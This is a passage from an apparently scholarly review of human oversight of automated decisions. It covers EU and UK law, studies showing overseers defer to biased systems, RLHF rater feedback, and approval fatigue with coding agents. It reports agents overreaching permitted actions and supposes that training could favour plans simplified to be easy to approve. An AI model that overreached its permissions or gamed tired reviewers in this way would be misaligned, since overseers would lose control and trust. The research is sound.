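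Smart Check would have been a harder case because a flag went first to an employee who could dismiss it, but an investigation could delay a payment that someone needed for rent. Whether the flag itself was a "decision" would depend on how often employees dismissed flags and how seriously a court took the delay.

The right to human intervention also changes when the decision is a credit score, because the person who intervenes works for the scoring agency and not the lender. An employee of SCHUFA, the German credit agency, can correct an entry and recalculate the score but can't grant the loan.

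### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company refused CK, an Austrian customer, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. CK then asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but it refused, even though the agency had told her nothing more. The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what she was entitled to know.

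An expert appointed by the Viennese court had said that the agency should give CK the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. So that she could check this information, the agency should also give her the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

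The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right. A system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. For profiling, the CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

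The Court reasoned that people need a right to an explanation because they can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. An explanation is therefore adequate only if the recipient can use it to object. Even an accurate list of influential features would be inadequate if CK couldn't understand it.

The suggestion about different data has a weakness, because it describes a counterfactual explanation and Bordt and colleagues showed that an organisation can choose from many of these. An agency could truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have helped and omit that a different address would have too. The words "actually applied" should rule out an invented or misleading account, but only someone with access to the model can check the account.

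The CJEU ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. A country can't fix the outcome in advance, as Austria did with a law that normally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The regulator or court, which is the forum in Bovens's terms, therefore gets the information even when the person affected gets only some of it.

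CK can use the explanation to contest her own result, but she has no equally direct way to make the agency justify its formula as applied to everyone else. The CJEU did address such formulas in SCHUFA, holding that a national law authorising automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures against discriminatory effects. But a regulator is better placed than a refused customer to find out whether an agency has complied.

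### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

Under the new wording, an organisation can less easily defend itself by pointing to the clerk who confirms 300 refusals a day, because the test is now explicitly what the person contributes. The wording also puts into an Act of Parliament what the European guidelines could only recommend. The Information Commissioner's Office asks for much the same in its AI guidance, which was written for the old Article 22. It says reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority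 and competence to go against it.

But Britain combined this stricter test with a looser rule. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone without relying on one of the three European exceptions. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain restricted. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

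The DWP agent probably passes the test for a refusal, because the agent examines the request without seeing the model's score, so the score can't have determined the agent's decision. The referral is less clear, because the model selects requests on its own and a referral can delay money that a claimant needs immediately. If a court considered that delay significant enough, the referral could itself be an automated decision, much like SCHUFA's score. The department's assurance that a final refusal always involves a human agent doesn't cover the referral. British courts no longer have to follow new CJEU judgments, though they may take them into account.

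### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that help make decisions about jobs, education, credit or public benefits. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. When a city buys a model from a company, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, can be both.

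Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
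- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Screeners in Allegheny County, who had to guess which data their tool used, would have had good grounds for complaint under these two articles.

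Baum and Laux argue that the human role in Article 14 of the AI Act differs from the one lawyers read into Article 22 of the GDPR. If an agent signs every refusal, Article 22 may not apply to those refusals, but signing alone doesn't make the agent an effective overseer. An organisation that names the same person for both roles may therefore comply with the GDPR but still break the AI Act.

Chiodo and colleagues criticize both articles for taking a "simplistic view" of human involvement, because neither accounts for the different ways of arranging it. This criticism is a little unfair to Article 14, since an overseer who can reverse an output has more influence than one who can only stop the system. However, a provider could apparently meet all of the article's listed requirements with a single check by the overseer at the end.

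Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain a decision they are subject to if it was based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

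Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require a solely automated decision. A refused claimant could use it even if an official had read the whole file, so it covers many of the decisions that the word "solely" excludes from Article 22. But it gives a right only to an explanation, not to a new decision, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A claimant who learns that a model played a large part in the decision would still need to appeal in the ordinary way or complain to the authority that enforces the Act.

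### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than two weeks before that date. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services. High-risk systems that form part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, the duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

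The amended *Article 113* postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act, which include Articles 14 and 26. The position of Article 86 is less clear. It belongs to Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. If a claimant invoked Article 86 today, the deployer would probably reply that no system is high-risk yet.

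According to Cooley, a system lawfully on the market before the new date in December 2027 can stay there without additional obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before then and change little afterwards. Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The original Act already set that date for public-sector systems in use before the duties began, so it probably applies only to those older systems. Even so, people who depend on public benefits could wait longest for the Act's protections.

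The Omnibus also weakened a duty, in force since February 2025, for providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the revised text, Cooley reports, the Commission and national governments instead "support and facilitate" such efforts. For now, the Act places little specific obligation on European organisations to train the people who check a high-risk system's output.

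### The case against relying on overseers

Better-trained overseers may not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by computer alone, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, and still others require human input to be "meaningful".

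Green argues that research gives little reason to believe people can do what these policies require. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong or biased. He also argues that the promise of human oversight makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so a government agency can adopt it without fixing it. The agency and the vendor can then blame the human when something goes wrong. Elish's crumple zone describes the same shift of blame after an accident, but Green argues that the harm starts earlier, when the promise of a human reviewer helps the system win approval.

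The first argument is too strong as a general rule. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong far less often when a person had reviewed them. These examples don't refute the second argument, because reviewers who catch some errors can also make it easier for an agency to keep a bad system.

The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, has since produced evidence that supports Green. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated.

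The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who had the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

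An experiment can't reproduce a real office, where a recruiter might meet the applicant or hear from a colleague that the system has been giving odd results. But there is reason to expect the same result there. Suppose a system recommends 60 percent of qualified men and 45 percent of equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews five of each would, on average, see three men and about two women recommended, which looks ordinary. The bias becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions. An auditor with the totals could find it in an afternoon, but an attentive overseer who sees one case at a time may never notice it.

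Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the people it plans to rely on can carry out the oversight it promises. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

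Amsterdam voluntarily did part of what Green's proposal would require. It tested its model before the pilot and also measured the bias of its caseworkers. The proposal would also have required it to test whether employees caught wrongful flags, and to seek the elected council's approval instead of only informing it. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't expressly require such a test of overseers. The proposal would be slow and expensive for small agencies, and a council can approve a bad system as easily as an official can, but the council would at least have to consider the system's purpose and could reject it.

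### Making oversight work

Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence and conclude that the law should set better conditions for oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) proposes four. In Chiodo and colleagues' summary, an overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the goals of oversight. Sterz and colleagues consider these conditions both necessary and sufficient for effective oversight.

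The AI Act covers these conditions unevenly, and Allegheny County's screeners show what each means in practice.

| Condition | Closest duty in the AI Act | Allegheny County's screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted |
| Self-control | Overseers remain aware of automation bias and have support | Often used their own judgement, but some felt pressure to follow the tool |
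| Power | Overseers have authority and can override or stop the system | Supervisors could override a label if they documented their reasons |
| Fitting intentions | No specific duty | Wanted to know whether a child needed a visit now, not whether a court would later remove the child |

People need more than awareness of automation bias to resist it. A clerk with 96 seconds per file, for example, may know about the bias and still not have time to resist it. The Act's reference to "support" could include a lighter workload, but a deployer could also decide that a training video is enough.

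The condition on intentions is the most awkward because it requires someone to define the goals of oversight. The screeners had the wrong intentions if the goal is to make the tool's predictions come true, but suitable ones if it is to protect families from harm, including groundless investigations. Article 14 suggests the second goal, since it defines the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. By that standard, the bankers and recruiters who put their employer's interests first fell short, even when they understood the recommendation and were free to reject it.

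Johann Laux assumes that some overseers will be incompetent or have bad incentives. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he finds that the AI Act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on making oversight effective. He borrows his remedy from democratic constitutions, which divide power, limit terms of office and let courts review decisions because anyone in power might fail.

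Laux derives six principles from this tradition. Overseers should have to justify what they do, hold their mandates for limited periods, decide collectively where possible and have limited powers. Their decisions should be open to challenge, and their work should be transparent. In a benefits office, two people might independently review a sample of flagged claims, change posts every year and record their reasons for accepting or rejecting each flag. Someone outside the team would then read the records. Allegheny County, by contrast, required reasons only when staff disagreed with the algorithm.

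These measures deal with some of the failures that Green describes. A second reviewer may catch what the first missed, and a reviewer who must explain agreement has a reason to read the file. But two reviewers who defer to the same score will agree with each other, and collective decisions will not reveal a bias that shows only in the totals. The AI Act already includes one such measure, a rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. Laux argues from political theory and did not test the principles on working overseers, so their effect on error rates is unknown.

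Green's demand for evidence and Laux's institutional safeguards complement each other. An office could insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations into each month's work, as airport security managers do with images of fake weapons, and publish how many its reviewers caught. If they caught very few, the office could no longer cite their presence as a safeguard. A regulator could require such tests under rules similar to the current ones, without waiting for a claimant to discover the problem from a single refusal.

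## Human raters and approval prompts in language-model systems

The overseers that European law describes usually check a score or a recommendation. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, people judge other things. During training, raters compare a model's answers, and their choices shape how it behaves. In use, some models work as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and stop to ask the user's permission. Developers decide in advance when raters compare answers and when agents ask permission.

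### How comparisons shape a model

Suppose a company is training a chatbot to advise benefit claimants, and one asks whether she can challenge a refused payment. A rater chooses between a short, confident answer and a longer one that warns her to check the deadline. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer.

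The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices. If *d* is A's score minus B's, then:

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference *d* is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. So if 73 of 100 raters pick A, its score ends up about one point above B's.

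The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original model. If A and B were the only possible answers and equally likely at the start, the best trade-off between score and penalty would make A e^(*d*/β) times as likely as B. With β at 1, the chatbot would give answer A 73 percent of the time, in line with the raters. With β at 0.2, A would be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as B, and the chatbot would give it more than 99 percent of the time. The warning about the deadline would almost disappear, although 27 of the 100 raters preferred the answer that contained it.

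Comparing answers is a form of labelling, the stage where Sicart and colleagues wanted people to reflect morally. Suppose one of the 73 raters thinks about claimants who miss deadlines and switches to answer B. The gap between the scores falls from 0.99 to 0.94, and with β at 0.2 the chatbot still gives answer A about 99 percent of the time. Her reflection affects the chatbot's answers much less than the developer's choice of β does.

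### What raters can question

Raters can sometimes ask about their instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model with comparisons from about 40 contractors. The researchers decided what the instructions should be, but contractors could ask them what an instruction meant in a shared chat room.

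Raters can't easily question the categories they are asked to apply. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients. They found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators shaped the work, and that annotators had to apply classifications they had not chosen. Earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to the annotators' own views. People at the companies largely took the imposed classifications for granted and treated labelling as a technical matter. The study concerned images, but a rater who compares two chatbot answers for "helpfulness" also applies someone else's category, and she can't use the rating form to object that a chatbot shouldn't be advising claimants at all.

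Better working conditions remove only some of these limits. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course with an AI learning assistant available to 159 students. Each week, every tutor was supposed to read at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant and write feedback on its behavior. The tutors knew the subject and met weekly with the teaching assistants, so they were much better placed to raise objections than someone who labels images for a distant client.

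The tutors still found the goal unclear. One said that tutors "really don't know what exactly is the goal for the AI". Another noticed judging a problem one way in one conversation and the opposite way in the next. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it affect students, so the feedback changed the assistant only once, when the researchers turned recurring themes into new standing instructions to keep explanations short and give away less in hints. One tutor suggested that students and tutors discuss how the assistant ought to behave. That discussion would have let them question the standard itself, which writing feedback on individual conversations did not.

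### When a model does the rating

Developers have also moved some of the rating from people to models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model use written principles to judge which answers were less harmful. They acknowledged choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research.

A *rubric* makes such a standard more specific. For the benefits chatbot, it might award three points for stating the deadline and two for explaining how to appeal, and subtract five for inventing a rule. A model can then grade thousands of answers without anyone reading them. Whoever chooses the criteria and the points makes most of the moral judgements, so the people who once compared answers may have no part in them.

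*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats the economic shift towards AI feedback as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models reliably. But written criteria have an advantage for accountability. A welfare charity could read a page of them and argue that five points is too small a penalty for an invented rule, but it could do little with 100,000 separate comparisons. This works only if the developer publishes the rubric and someone has the authority to make the developer respond.

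### Asking permission during a task

Coding agents are the most familiar agents that ask for approval. A developer might tell one to repair a failing program, and the agent might propose an edit, ask to run a test, and later ask to delete an old folder. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users could approve or refuse each request, or turn the prompts off.

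Approval prompts often contain little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow the action. A short command can also start a long script that the prompt doesn't display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files.

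The form of an approval prompt also limits what the user can communicate. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that agents distinguish between rejection of one action and rejection of the whole approach. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may think that the folder matters, or that the agent has misunderstood the job. The agent cannot tell which from a plain "no", so it may propose another step in the same wrong direction.

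### The argument that oversight wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing an agent through approval prompts damages the abilities that oversight depends on. In their account, a user has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while also trying to finish a job, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. After many prompts, the user stops paying close attention, a problem these and other researchers call *approval fatigue*.

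They add a slower effect, drawn from a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. In their account, her "irony of automation" is that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to step in when they are most needed. A developer who has let an agent write the code for a year may be slower to spot its faults, and is also less familiar with this particular program.

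Mitchell and colleagues think the damage could also feed back into training. If a company treats approval as a sign of success, a tired user's click rewards the agent just as a careful judgement does. Over time, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it, but it shows how the two fixed points might affect each other.

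### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve commands without checking them, because most of the commands may have been harmless. A better test is to show people a command they should refuse.

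Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 paid testers, who took part in a coding study without knowing which behaviour the company was measuring. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

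The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't explain why even fresh testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment that didn't contain their own work. Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so independent researchers should repeat it.

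The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused six of the 116 that it let through, so adding them to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent. A developer with a live system at stake might do much better than the testers, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems.

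By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users had at some time bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A user who clicks "don't ask again" when tired may not want the same setting next month.

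Unreviewed approval was also common in a survey conducted outside the company, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which covered 203 developers who used coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was 61 percent. Careful code review may miss that an agent read a password file, because reading the file leaves no trace in the code.

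Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish cause, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone make people more careful.

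The evidence for Bainbridge's slower effect, the gradual loss of skill, is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on reduced critical thinking and lost skills, but some of it concerns essay writing and ordinary chatbots. They also respond to the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that people judge the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they are asked to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out, and only studies that follow the same overseers for years could show whether their skills decline.

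### When checking means doing the work again

An argument about policing suggests that even an alert, skilled reviewer may have an impossible job. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) contrast single-task tools with general-purpose language models. A single-task tool might give an officer a risk score, to which the officer adds knowledge of the wider situation. A language model can write the whole analysis in the officer's place.

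Relins and Birks argue that to find a mistake in that analysis, an officer must either already know the right answer, which makes the model unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save. The text is also fluent and persuasive whether or not it is right, so an officer can't judge the reasoning by the quality of the writing. They conclude that for many tasks an agency can't have both the full time savings and meaningful human review, and they call for a pause in police use until there is evidence about how the models behave in specific policing tasks.

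The contrast with older tools is overstated, since the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment failed to correct a discriminatory system that gave them simple recommendations. The argument also relies on the assumption that checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, which isn't always true. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts, but anyone can check 89 × 97 with one multiplication.

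A police summary falls somewhere in between. Suppose a model condenses 40 witness statements into 12 claims, each with a page reference. An officer can quickly check all 12 and catch a van of the wrong colour or an invented time. But if the model has left out a witness who saw a different van, the officer won't find her through the references and has to read the other statements. The argument therefore holds for omissions and questions of emphasis, but much less for claims with a cited source.

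An agency could also check fewer summaries but check each one fully. If one in ten summaries omitted something important, officers who reread all the statements behind 20 of 200 summaries would have nearly a 90 percent chance of finding at least one omission. This would take a tenth of the work of checking all 200, and the agency could learn that it had a problem. It wouldn't correct the summaries that nobody reread, and a suspect named in one of them would still need a way to challenge it.

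Developers often use quick checks to oversee agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Some read an agent's plan and treated it as a reliable account of what the agent then did. Others relied on automated tests and took passing as proof that the code was correct. One developer thought that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But someone still has to decide what to test, and Relins and Birks cite research in which programs that passed their tests were often unfit for use.

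People may scrutinize plans more than individual permission requests because they know what they asked for. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of permission requests. They probably rejected some plans because of taste or a change of mind rather than danger. Even so, the gap suggests that people will object when they understand a proposal and refusing it can still change the work.

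An experiment with office agents tested how much clearer information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests involving email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send a file, and its name and recipient both looked fine, but the file contained the full invoice records. Each volunteer saw one of four prompts:

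| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

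In the last prompt, volunteers read that the attachment came from raw invoice records and would go to the auditor. They checked requests faster than with the log and approved fewer unsafe ones, but with only 20 people per prompt, the drop in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. The larger drop, from 55.0 to 32.5 percent, came from giving people more information. Reviewers using the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had only 12 decisions to make. At these speeds, a user with 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on the short descriptions or 55 minutes on the best version.

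### Friction, training and better interfaces

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add "strategic friction", which makes a person think before approving. The user might record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval relies on. Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer approval requests, with the agent working freely within set limits and presenting all its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work. Adding questions to every prompt without reducing the number of prompts would make approval fatigue worse.

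Other proposed tasks fall to the organisations that use agents. Staff would regularly work without AI to keep up their skills, and would learn which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention flags. They would take breaks and rotate between tasks. Managers would drop output targets that discourage careful review, and would avoid appointing overseers who benefit from approving the agent's requests. The last rule would exclude most developers from overseeing their own agents, because developers want the job finished.

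Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and tracking whether reviewers approve faster over time. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. The proposals draw on research into automation and human–computer interaction, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together on people who oversee agents. Early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

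The study of the eight tutors shows how some changes worked over a longer period. After the tutors called the work repetitive and boring in the first workshop, Faas and colleagues added five features to the interface, which let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, receive comments on their feedback and message students. A sixth change, new instructions for the assistant, let the tutors see their feedback have an effect.

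The filter made the work more interesting because tutors could choose which conversations to read, and sharing them created what one tutor called "a sense of community". After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher and one rated it the same. But all but one rated the task as no more connected to other people than before, perhaps because sharing had shown them what they were missing. They also remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference. The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so the changes in ratings may have come from the passing of the term rather than the interface. It measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many faults they caught.

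Faas and colleagues conclude that if an overseer's intervention isn't connected to the system's behaviour, an interface can't supply that connection. This agrees with the findings on fairness toolkits, where developers could document a harm but couldn't make a manager respond. A feedback inbox can show a tutor that someone has read a comment, but for the comment to matter, the lecturer would have to change the assistant or explain why not.

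### Who answers for an approved action

Some researchers would move human oversight to before and after the task. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save. They propose that she write down her rules and values in advance, including when the agent must consult her, and afterwards inspect what it did and revise the rules.

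*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested plain-language rules, written by people with no professional software background, about which consequences an agent was allowed to cause. Salerno and colleagues report that 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and that the written rules blocked less overreach than either individual approvals or an automated reviewer. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreach when it occurred. Rules that refer difficult cases to the user therefore still rely on the same approval prompts.

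Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the rules must answer for what the agent does, even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Having to explain is milder than punishment, and it would give anyone the agent harmed a person to question. But she may have had little idea what the agent would do, and she could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones if no one else explained their part. Baum and colleagues reduce this danger by separating the points at which things can go wrong. If she forgot to say that unpublished results were confidential, the omission is hers, but if she said so clearly and the agent still sent them to a journalist, the company that built it presumably has more to explain.

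To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs records of the rules, the agent's actions and what the user saw. Only 41 of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. If the only record is a click on "approve", the investigator can identify who gave permission but can't tell whether the prompt gave them any reason to refuse.

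## Proposals that let people question the whole system

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that human review in government often comes at the end of a chain of decisions. Several proposals would let people question the earlier decisions as well. Some would let communities examine a system throughout its life, others would give individuals a legal right to contest its decisions, and others still would require an institution to justify the system to a body that could refuse it.

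### Interrogative reasoning

According to the Theory of Interrogative Reasoning, ethical failures in AI come mainly from who holds power over a system, whom institutions believe and when they listen. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory and some early attempts to apply it. Jameila "Meme" Styles, who coined the term, founded Measure, an organisation that supports community-led evaluation. She writes that in education, healthcare and public safety, the people harmed by a system were often the first to notice the harm, but that institutions dismissed their accounts as anecdotal or premature until it was widespread.

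The theory asks three questions. Who is close enough to a harm to recognise it early and name it clearly? Whom do institutions believe when someone presents evidence of it? And when do the people closest to the harm enter the loop, with enough access to shape, pause or redirect the system? Five principles follow:

- *Proximity*: people close to a harm have expertise about it.
- *Several people in the loop*: a single decision-maker, especially a distant one, can't adequately question consequences that other people live with.
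- *Continuity*: questioning has to go on, because bias changes as a system grows and incentives shift.
- *Belief*: a warning leads to change only if the institution believes the people who give it.
- *Timing*: even an accurate warning does little if it comes too late, or if the response does.

People affected by a system can spot some of its faults more easily than others. A claimant knows how a late payment affects her, but not whether people in her group wait longer than everyone else. Similarly, Amsterdam's Participation Council could warn of discrimination but couldn't measure it. Sylvester Johnson, one of the essay's four contributors, accepts that technical expertise is needed but argues that it isn't enough.

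The principle about belief also has limits, because an office that believed every complaint without checking would sometimes withdraw a sound model. If the office instead demanded statistical proof from each claimant, it would learn of problems only once the harm was large. Claimants would gain more if the office had to investigate their reports and give reasons when it found nothing wrong.

### Checkpoints with the power to pause

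Jose Teran, another contributor, turns the theory into steps for an engineering team. Before training a model, the team would write down who benefits from the model's objective, who bears most of the risk, and how else it could define success. For example, a benefits office could define success as the amount of fraud it stops or as the share of honest people it pays on time. Its choice would affect which past cases it collects and how it labels them.

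During development, the people most likely to be harmed would work through scenarios with the team and give early warnings. The organisation would launch the system in stages, with compulsory intervals for questions. Teran wants these warnings to reach someone who can pause or redirect deployment, because questioning that can't change anything is only symbolic. The organisation would also set thresholds in advance, based on unusual statistics and reports of harm.

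Like approval prompts, these checkpoints are fixed points that somebody chooses before the project starts, but people can question more at them, and their objections can have a greater effect. At the checkpoint before training, a claimant could argue that the office should check identities better instead of scoring people, and could in theory delay the project.

A city that buys a finished model has no training stage to interrupt, so it would need a checkpoint before it signs the contract. GovAI Coalition's *Taking IT to the streets; Announcing the Community Engagement Handbook for AI* similarly suggests that residents can help shape goals before a public agency asks companies for bids.

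The thresholds could be hard to set fairly. Suppose an office pauses its model after 25 complaints in a month. If the model wrongly flags 20 of the 100 applicants who speak a minority language, all 20 could complain without pausing it. But 25 members of a campaign could pause it even if the model had handled their cases correctly. A threshold based on each group's rate of complaints would help the language group, but only if the office knew which groups to count. Styles and colleagues give no example of a threshold and don't say who would set it.

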